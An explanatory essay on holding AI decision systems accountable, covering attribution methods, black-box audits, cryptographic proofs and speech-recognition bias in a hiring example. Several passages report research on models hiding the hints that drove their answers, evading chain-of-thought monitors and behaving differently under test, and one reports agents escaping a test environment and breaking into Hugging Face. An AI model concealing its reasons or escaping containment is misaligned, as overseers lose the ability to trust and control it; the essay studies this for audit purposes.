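The result is less definite than it looks. Alone, income would raise the score by 0.2 and postcode by 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present. Shapley's method splits that 0.3 equally, so more than half of the postcode's share comes from its combination with income. The Bayreuth court's method of leaving out one item at a time would give 0.5 for income and 0.4 for postcode, which is also correct because it measures something different.

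Somebody also has to decide what "without postcode" means, since most models need a value for every feature. The software may fill in an average or use values from other applicants, and the shares change with that choice.

Even if everyone agreed on the 0.25 attribution, they could still disagree about whether the bank was right to use the postcode. People who live there may have less secure jobs and repay less often, or the postcode may mostly stand in for ethnicity. The attribution would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a forum needs data on who lives there and who repaid. To judge the bank, it then needs a legal or moral standard for what a lender may take into account.

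### Explanations that contradict each other

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Of these, 21 (84%) had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

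Krishna and colleagues then measured the problem. They applied six explanation methods to several kinds of model, trained on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, change the input and record how the output changes. The other four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes to the input.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for the loan data, with 20 features, and worse still for news articles, where every word is a feature. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into larger patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings).

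A second group of practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Disagreement between explanation methods matters more for accountability than for debugging. An engineer who gets two different explanations can investigate further, but a bank that has to explain a refusal can run six methods and send the applicant the explanation that mentions her income and not her postcode, without writing anything false. As with fairness measures, the bank should have to choose its method, and how it treats missing features, before it sees the results.

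In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves. One such question is whether a slightly higher income would lower the risk. The result applies to methods whose shares add up to the score, as in the example, and which, when two models are added together, give each input the sum of its shares in the two models. Shapley-based methods have both properties.

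In the two-feature example, the Shapley values came from only four scores. Two models that agreed on those scores would have identical attributions, even if they differed everywhere in between. An extra 100 euros a month could lower the applicant's risk under one model and raise it under the other.

A defender of attribution can fairly reply that this is a worst case. Real credit models are often much more predictable, and a lender can require that the predicted risk never rise with income. The theorem also doesn't rule out a simple test, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Anyone who wants to know what a higher income would do can enter one and run the model. For the person refused, the result is usually more useful than an attribution, and this approach is close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

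### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can write a plausible explanation in plain English that reads like the account a forum wants from an actor, but the reasons it gives may have had nothing to do with its output. For example, if asked why it gave an interview answer 6 out of 10, the language tool in the telephone interview might write that the vocabulary was limited, whether or not vocabulary affected the score. The same problem applies to the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, that many newer models write out before they answer.

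Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

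Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Both models mentioned it less often on harder questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to use the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

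The models are from early 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. A model can also often answer the questions used without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that written steps reveal more when a task is too hard to do without them. This is somewhat reassuring for long calculations but less so for hiring, because a model can easily score a transcript without written steps.

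Interpretability researchers try to bypass the stated reasons by looking inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is correct but wasn't the method it had used. The researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is impressive as science but not enough for a court that needs to know about one applicant.

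Findings of this kind usually apply to a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* is an attempt to extend them to all inputs close to that one, and its results for GPT-2 suggest that such guarantees are still far from covering the much larger models that firms use.

For now, a forum can learn more by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. If the applicant suspects that misheard words lowered her score, someone can correct the transcript and have the model score it again several times. If the average score rises from 6 to 8, the errors mattered, whatever explanation the model produced.

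### The case for a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should avoid the problem altogether. Her 2019 article is titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

She argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and people who receive an explanation can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

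Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or previous convictions. In her example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Predictive multiplicity makes this less surprising, because when many models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

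Complex models are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues say of deep neural networks, and this is the usual objection to using readable ones. The advantage is clear for speech, images and free text, but much less clear for tables of facts. In the Catalan prison data, a points scorecard did almost as well as a tree ensemble. Even a small gain in accuracy can matter to the people it affects, but a deployer who wants it should have to show that it is real and justifies losing a readable rule. Vendors have little reason to make that comparison unasked, because a one-page scorecard is hard to sell as a proprietary product.

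People who can read a model may still miss its errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. A recruiter who understands the formula may trust it more.

The telephone interview also meets Rudin's standard only in part. The ranking model, with its two weights, meets it, but the language tool and the speech recogniser that feed it do not. To follow her advice in full, the firm would have to stop scoring the wording or have a person score it against written criteria.

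### Are human deciders any easier to read?

Some people think it is a double standard to demand reasons from a model when nobody could extract them from a recruiter's brain. The Niskanen Center's *whither algorithmic accountability* quotes the investor Vijay Pande, who says that human intelligence "is — and always has been — a black box".

Psychologists have good evidence for the premise. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none mentioned its position. They were much like the models that followed a hint and gave some other reason.

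Wood and Rebera, who want people to keep control of opaque systems, unintentionally support the premise too. They value human judgement partly because it is hard to write down as rules. If they are right, a recruiter with excellent judgement can't fully explain that judgement to a rejected applicant either.

Courts and employers distrust unexplained human decisions, which is one reason they use written criteria, interview panels and appeals. If people whose motives are hidden need such checks, so do models whose workings are hidden. Models can also affect more people. A biased recruiter may see a few hundred applicants a year, while one vendor's models can screen millions.

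Machines can also meet a higher standard than people in one respect, because an auditor can rerun their decisions. The auditor can put the same application through a stored copy of a model a thousand times and change only the name, whereas a recruiter can't forget an applicant's name and judge her again. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that the biases of human decision-makers are hard to find, while an organisation can commit a computer system to a stated rule in advance and check it afterwards. It seems fair to ask for such checks from any organisation that has chosen software over people, provided that it kept the version it used.

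## Testing a system from outside and proving claims about it

An auditor who cannot read a model can still send it job applications and count the results. Researchers tested human employers this way long before AI, by sending them invented CVs. But the results apply only to the system that the developer let the auditor test, which may not be the one that judged a particular applicant.

### Changing one trait at a time

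A paired test compares two applications that differ in a single trait. Suppose an auditor suspects that the language tool in the telephone interview marks down people who leave out articles such as "a" and "the". She could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the outcome in advance, for example a total above 6.5, which is enough for an interview.
2. Take 1,000 past transcripts and make a copy of each, with some of the articles removed and nothing else changed.
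3. Run both texts through the same version of the software, in random order.
4. Sort the pairs by outcome.

The results might look like this:

| | Edited transcript passes | Edited transcript fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 382 | 42 |
| Original fails | 18 | 558 |

The 940 pairs in which both texts passed or both failed are no help. If missing articles made no difference, the other 60 pairs would split about evenly, but they split 42 to 18. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, divides the difference by the square root of the total:

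(42 − 18)/√(42 + 18) = 24/7.75 ≈ 3.1

Chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero only about twice in a thousand tests, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the tool penalises missing articles. The penalty is small, since the originals pass 42.4% of the time and the edited transcripts 40.0%, an impact ratio of 0.94. An auditor who only checked whether the ratio was above 0.8 would have missed the penalty.

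If the software gives different answers to the same text, the auditor has to repeat each run. In the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, a language model might choose a candidate 13 times out of 20. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 82%, so 20 runs on one pair of candidates prove little. The auditor needs many pairs or hundreds of runs.

Some traits are also hard to change alone. To test how the speech recogniser handles accents, the auditor would need recordings of different people reading the same answers, and those people would differ in pitch and speed too. A paired test can miss indirect discrimination because it holds everything else constant. If a model penalises postcodes where many members of a minority live, changing only the names on the applications will not reveal that bias. To find it, the auditor has to compare real groups of applicants,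 which takes far more people.

### How many people an audit needs

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

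If an employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women, *n* = 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 384 people in each group. If it selects 5% of men and 4% of women, *n* = 7.84 × 0.0859/0.0001, or about 6,700. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but the second audit needs more than 17 times as many people because the gap in selection rates is one percentage point instead of ten. A rule based on the impact ratio is therefore hardest to enforce against the most selective employers.

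The formula also shows that paired tests are worth the extra effort, because they need much smaller samples. Detecting a gap between 42.4% and 40.0% would take about 6,600 people in each of two unrelated groups, but only about 800 pairs like those in the table.

New York City's rules for hiring tools require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not define the term. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex, so that part of the analysis excludes applicants who did not state theirs. Even an employer with many applicants may then have too few left. The rules allow invented test data in that case but do not specify how to create it.

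The same paper compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn either one has to supply the evidence. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. These figures are compatible with a true impact ratio anywhere from about 0.59 to 1.09. The tool passes if the law presumes it is fair until somebody proves otherwise, but fails if the employer has to prove that the ratio is at least 0.8. Putting the burden on the employer seems better, because the employer, unlike the applicant, can collect more data.

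An auditor may find no failures even in a system that sometimes fails. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible. This bound is about 3/*n*, so after 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 people a year for a vendor that screens a million applicants. Lowering the bound to one in ten thousand takes 30,000 clean tests.

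This calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use. An auditor who writes 300 neat transcripts herself learns little about how the system handles applicants on bad telephone lines.

### What more access adds

All of these tests need only black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should often get more, and distinguish four kinds of access:

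| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Paired tests, error rates, attempts to provoke failures by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Searches for failures guided by that information |
| White-box | The weights, the internal states and the ability to retrain the model | Faster and stronger searches for failures, study of the model's internal workings, tests for hidden abilities |
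| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision that somebody made |

Their main argument is that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. She can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but if she finds none, that is weak evidence that there are none. Developers who know the tests can also correct the model's answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault.

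Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, she can also check whether the model's internal states differ between conservative and liberal users. If nobody can identify a user's politics from those states, the model is much less likely to be adapting to them.

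*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, while accepting that some audits need more. Black-box access lets the auditor reuse the same test after the developer has rebuilt the model. It also provides evidence about the finished model, whereas the same training data can produce many different models.

Black-box tests cannot reveal what a system's developers intended. The paper cites Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when it ranked posts. The company's own staff later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the training procedure could have asked about that choice years before a whistleblower made it public.

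Companies have an interest in this debate. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the value of access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how far into a model its access reached.

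Access to a model's internal layers hardly helped the artificial auditors measure a fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups' average predictions. On simple models with five inputs, increasing the number of queries from 4 to as many as 100 reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor network was reasonably large. Access to the internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees.

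Auditors also tried to detect cheating, which in this experiment meant that a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors who saw only a yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries they made. When they could see the model's raw score and all its internal layers, their detection score rose to roughly 0.7 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

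In another experiment, the auditors had to spot lies told by four large language models. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With full access they scored 0.99, but this fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on. A lie detector that works in the laboratory may therefore be of little use to a court.

These auditors learned from thousands of examples labelled as honest or dishonest, which a real auditor would rarely have, and other methods might do better with the same access. Still, the results suggest that an auditor testing a hiring tool for bias should first insist on enough queries and good data, but needs to see inside the system if the dispute is about whether the vendor is answering honestly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claimed that black-box results were guaranteed to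 match how an AI system behaves in practice. Goyal and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that paper, show why this holds only if the answers come from the real model. Even the real model may behave differently when it detects a test, which Rost calls adversarial opacity.

Developers often object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk. A developer can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface without handing over the weights, or invite them to work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, where the secrets are at least as sensitive.

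Access still depends mostly on who the auditor is. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a developer's own staff may see everything, while outside researchers often have to rely on black-box tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds the same limit in safety tests of the most advanced models. It proposes three standard levels of access, and the highest might suit models whose release depends on the test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can still decide how much to show.

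### Which version the auditor tested

An audit is useful to a rejected applicant only if it covers the version of the model that rejected her. Vendors can change a model without telling anyone. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a company selling access to a language model may save money by using a smaller one than it advertised. Solberg (2026) adds in *Sable* that the customer receives only text and cannot tell whether the company has compressed the weights or cut the answer short.

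An employer can check for changes by regularly sending the same test inputs. Two inputs are enough for the ranking model. An applicant with a wording score of 10 and no experience should get 7, and one with a wording score of 0 and ten years of experience should get 3. If either total changes, the weights have changed.

The language tool is harder to check because its answers vary. To detect a fall in its pass rate from 50% to 40% on a fixed set of transcripts, the employer would need about 384 runs before the change and another 384 after it. A different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Solberg notes that rounding in computer arithmetic can make the same weights produce different results, depending on the software and on how many requests the computer handles together.

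Good records are therefore much more useful than trying to work out afterwards what happened. *Accountability Capture* distinguishes records *from* a system, which show what it did, from records *about* it, such as test results, risk assessments and staff manuals. A court hearing the rejected applicant's case would need both kinds. The log might show that version 3.2 of the language tool scored her transcript in May, while the audit report might show that the auditor tested version 3.1 in January. Without version numbers in both, nobody could tell that the audit didn't cover the version that scored her.

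The postponed part of the EU's AI Act will require hiring tools to log events automatically. But these records can contain personal data about applicants and staff, and a survey of 100 practitioners in *Accountability Capture* found that some employees resist record-keeping imposed on them. A firm could limit these problems by deleting recordings once the time for a challenge has passed, while keeping the version history for much longer.

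Even a careful log depends on the vendor's honesty if it identifies the model only by version number, since the vendor can change the weights without changing the number. Recording a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the file of weights, guards against this. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash.

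### Who can insist on an audit

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under one of them, AB 1405, from January 2029 only registered auditors may check AI systems for compliance with state law. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. The state is due to open the register in 2027.

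The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher, voluntary status as "independent verification organizations". If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the fact that the company had an audit by one of these organizations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state could not let industry "grade its own homework". But neither law requires a developer or deployer to have an audit, so a company can avoid independent scrutiny by not having one. The laws may still improve the audits that happen. AB 1405 requires each report to describe the audit's limitations, and an auditor who had only black-box access should say so there.

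California has gone further for companion chatbots. SB 1119, also signed in September, requires independent child safety audits of the companies that operate them, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as large language models. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. These powers could cover the language model behind an interview tool, but not a vendor's small ranking model.

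Without such powers, the company can set the terms of an outside investigation, even after a serious incident. When autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was done by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A rejected job applicant has much less leverage than those researchers had.

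### Committing to a model in advance

Cryptography can let outsiders check a decision without trusting the company or seeing its model. Before it judges anyone, the company publishes a commitment, such as a hash of the model's weights combined with a long random number. The company cannot later swap the weights without anyone noticing, and outsiders learn nothing about the weights from the hash. The random number matters for small models. If the ranking model's two weights have two decimal places and add up to 1, there are only 101 possibilities, and without the random number a rival could hash them all and see which one matched.

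When somebody later questions a decision, the company produces a proof that the model it committed to gives that output for that input. A zero-knowledge proof shows this without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights.

It seems odd that anyone could check a long calculation without repeating it, but a small example shows one way. Suppose a firm claims that its ranking model gave three applicants these totals:

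| Wording score | Years of experience | Claimed total | Random multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 2 |

After the firm has stated the totals, the checker picks a multiplier for each row, multiplies the row's figures by it, and adds up each column. The wording scores give 3 × 6 + 8 + 2 × 6 = 38, the years of experience 36 and the totals 37.4. If the totals are right, then 0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 36 must also equal 37.4, and it does. Had the firm raised the first total to 6.7, the totals column would have come to 40.4. A firm could make several false totals cancel out only by guessing the multipliers, and it has almost no chance of that if they are large random numbers.

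With three applicants this saves no work, but with a million the checker applies the weights once instead of a million times. Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications and additions, and Solberg's system uses a more elaborate version of this method. The checker in the example has to know the two weights, but the real systems check the equations against the commitment.

The company also has to commit to the input, or it could change an application before proving anything about it. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the customers themselves give the auditor a commitment to each query they made. If the company changes a recorded query before the audit, the check fails. An applicant could hold a similar commitment for her interview.

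An auditor could use such proofs to check whether the model now running is the one that third parties evaluated, as *AViD Workshop 2026* explains. It also reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

### How long the proofs take

Proofs about large models have become much faster since 2024. The table shows some of the measurements. The FairZK figures come from Zhang and Dong (2025), and the others come from Solberg, who built Sable.

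| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | The model's output, for 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | The model's output | 22 seconds | Yes |
| FairZK (2025) | 47 million weights | A fairness property | 343 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after each of 24 texts | 223 seconds for all 24 | Yes |
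| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | The model's output, for 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but part of the speedup comes from a newer graphics card, and Sable does not have to hide anything. FlashProve, built by Anthropic, handles the largest model, but by default it proves only one token per text, and it does not check the random choices many language models make when generating text.

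Checking a proof is usually quicker than making one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran the proof system zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. Producing a proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method is much faster because it opens only selected paths through the network. Committing to a whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds. But the proof reveals the weights along those paths and does not check the rest of the calculation.

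Cost is no longer a convincing reason to refuse a proof for an occasional disputed decision. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens, enough for a fairly long interview transcript, costs 6.4 cents. Proving every decision is less practical because a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation.

Sable's proofs also require whole-number arithmetic, so the company has to run a modified model. The modified model had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the original's 83.2%. A proof about the modified model is worthless if the company used the original to judge the applicant. Solberg warns that Sable would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models that are already public.

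Researchers have also started to prove how a company trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for the steps it measured, on models of 125 million to 13 billion weights. A forum could use such proofs to check a developer's claims about training, but it would still need other evidence to link a decision to the model.

### Proving that a model is fair

A company can also prove a property of its model as a whole. FairZK proves a bound on unfairness while keeping the model secret. Zhang and Dong calculate the bound from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, so the proof doesn't have to include running the model on a whole dataset. Their model has 47 million weights, which is small for a language model but more than enough for most hiring or credit scores.

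Someone still has to choose the fairness measure before the proof can begin. As with ordinary audits, a company that chooses its own measure can pick one its model passes, so a regulator should set both the measure and the limit.

The proof also does not show that the inputs are accurate. In the telephone interview example, the employer could prove that the language tool and the ranking model both ran correctly on the applicant's transcript, even though the transcript contains misheard words.

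A cryptographic proof also cannot show whether the committed rule is a good one. A bank could prove to every applicant that it applied its loan scorecard exactly as promised, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether the scorecard may take postcodes into account.

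## AI inside voice systems

The speech recogniser in the telephone interview came with the telephone system, and similar software now comes with medical records systems and police cameras.

### How a recording becomes a transcript

Most current recognisers work in four steps:

1. The software cuts the recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how loud each slice is at different pitches. Engineers call these measurements sound features.
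2. A neural network, the encoder, turns the features into lists of numbers that represent each sound together with the sounds around it.
3. A second network, the decoder, takes those numbers and the text so far, and gives every possible next token a probability.
4. The program adds the most probable token, or keeps a few likely versions of the sentence and chooses between them later. It repeats step 3 until the decoder predicts that the text has ended.

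Suppose the applicant says "I led a team" on a crackling line, and the decoder gives "let" a probability of 0.48 and "led" 0.45. The transcript will read "I let a team", and nobody who reads it can see how close the choice was. The transcript is a prediction of what she said, though readers can easily mistake it for a record. Some recognisers also give a confidence figure for each word, but the recruiter won't see it if the telephone system passes on only the text.

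*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts speech recognisers into three generations by how much they use knowledge of language. The first converts sound to letters without any such knowledge. The second includes Whisper, released by OpenAI in 2022, which learned likely word sequences from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The third passes the encoded sound to a large language model already trained on written text.

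Speech recognition systems use patterns in what people usually say to interpret speech on a bad line, but this also makes their mistakes more fluent. In one test, Whisper turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a recruiter reading the transcript would have no reason to question.

### Measuring the errors

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the applicant says "I led a team of six clerks" and the transcript reads "I let team of six new clerks", "led" is wrong, "a" is missing and "new" is added, so the WER is 3/7, or about 0.43. WER counts the missing "a" as heavily as the misheard "led".

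Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, used word error rate (WER) to compare commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched the recordings by the speaker's age and gender, and checked the output against expert human transcripts. The average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate overall, with a WER of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers.

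Average word error rates do not show how many transcripts were unusable. If a transcript is unusable when its error rate is above 0.5, 23% of the snippets from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues found that the gap in error rates was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which points to the part of the software that handles sound. Vocabulary was not the problem, since the recognisers' word lists covered 98 to 99% of what both groups said. Grammar did not seem to explain the gap either, because the Black speakers' sentences were slightly easier on average for publicly available language models to predict. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a person's speech. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their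 median error rate was close to that of the white speakers in California.

An employer buying a telephone system at the time would probably not have heard any of this from the supplier. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies had disclosed, classifies the gap as one that the five companies did not disclose before or after the study.

### What has changed since 2020

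Speech recognisers now make far fewer mistakes. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine freely available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The gap has shrunk from 16 percentage points in the 2020 study to about 6, but the error rate for Black speakers has grown from just under twice the rate for white speakers to three times. In all nine models, Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups compared.

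These figures are probably too favourable for a telephone interview, because people who read a prompt aloud speak more clearly than people who are thinking about an answer. The 2020 figures come from different recordings, so part of the improvement since then may be due to easier material.

A speech recogniser can be about equally accurate for two groups and much less accurate for a third. Whisper-large-v3 had similar error rates for Black and white speakers, at 10.2% and 9.4%. On another set of recordings, its word error rate was 7.5% for American accents and 19.0% for Indian ones, worse than the 13.2% of a smaller Whisper model. About half of its errors on Indian accents were added words, often the same phrase repeated. An employer that upgraded to the larger model would have made its interviews less accurate for applicants with Indian accents, and would not have noticed if it had compared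 only Black and white speakers.

Fewer independent figures exist for commercial products. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that four such products had an average WER of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. But they tested the 2022 versions, with four speakers in each group reading word lists, so the results are weak evidence about the products a firm would buy today.

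Newer voice agents can answer speech directly, without transcribing it first. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two of them on spoken questions in different accents. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly for General American speakers and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. If such an agent conducts the interview, any transcript in the file may come from a separate recogniser, so an auditor cannot conclude from an error-free transcript that the agent understood the applicant.

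### Five words in the telephone interview

Suppose the applicant's wording score depends on five words: "led", "budget", "payroll", "deadline" and "Spanish". If a recogniser gets each word right with probability 1 − WER, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is (1 − WER)⁵. At the 2020 averages, this is 0.81⁵, or 35%, for a white applicant and 0.65⁵, or 12%, for a Black applicant. The table shows the same calculation for three of the models that Ginjala and colleagues tested.

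| Recogniser | WER, white speakers | WER, Black speakers | All five words survive, white | All five words survive, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five products, 2020 | 19% | 35% | 35% | 12% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 61% | 58% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 67% | 52% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 87% | 64% |

With the most accurate model, both applicants do much better than in 2020, but the gap between them is still about 23 percentage points. Small differences in word error rate add up when a decision depends on several words.

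The calculation is only a rough guide. WER counts added words as errors, although they do not remove any of the five. Errors also cluster in noisy stretches and in the speech of particular people. More transcripts would therefore keep all five words than the table suggests, while others would lose several at once. But names and technical terms are often harder to recognise than the average word.

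The recogniser can also add a grammar mistake that the applicant never made. If it drops the "a" from "I led a team", the text that reaches the language tool is missing an article, and some language models give applicants lower scores for that.

Only the telephone company is sure to know that speech recognition was used. If the firm has kept the recording, somebody can count the errors in the applicant's own transcript without needing group statistics. If it has kept only the transcript, a misheard "let" looks like her own poor English.

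### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes write whole sentences that are not in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers found invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%), or 312 transcripts in all.

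Of the Whisper transcripts that contained invented text, 38% were judged harmful because the additions described violence, made up facts about people, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. When one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added a passage containing the words "so he killed a number of people". Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for those without it (1.2%), and more often in recordings with a larger share of silence. An applicant who pauses to think, or who stammers, may therefore be more likely to have invented words added to their transcript.

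When a transcript contains an ordinary mistake, readers can often guess what the speaker actually said, as with "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", an example from Koenecke and colleagues. They can't do this with an invented sentence, because it doesn't correspond to anything the speaker said.

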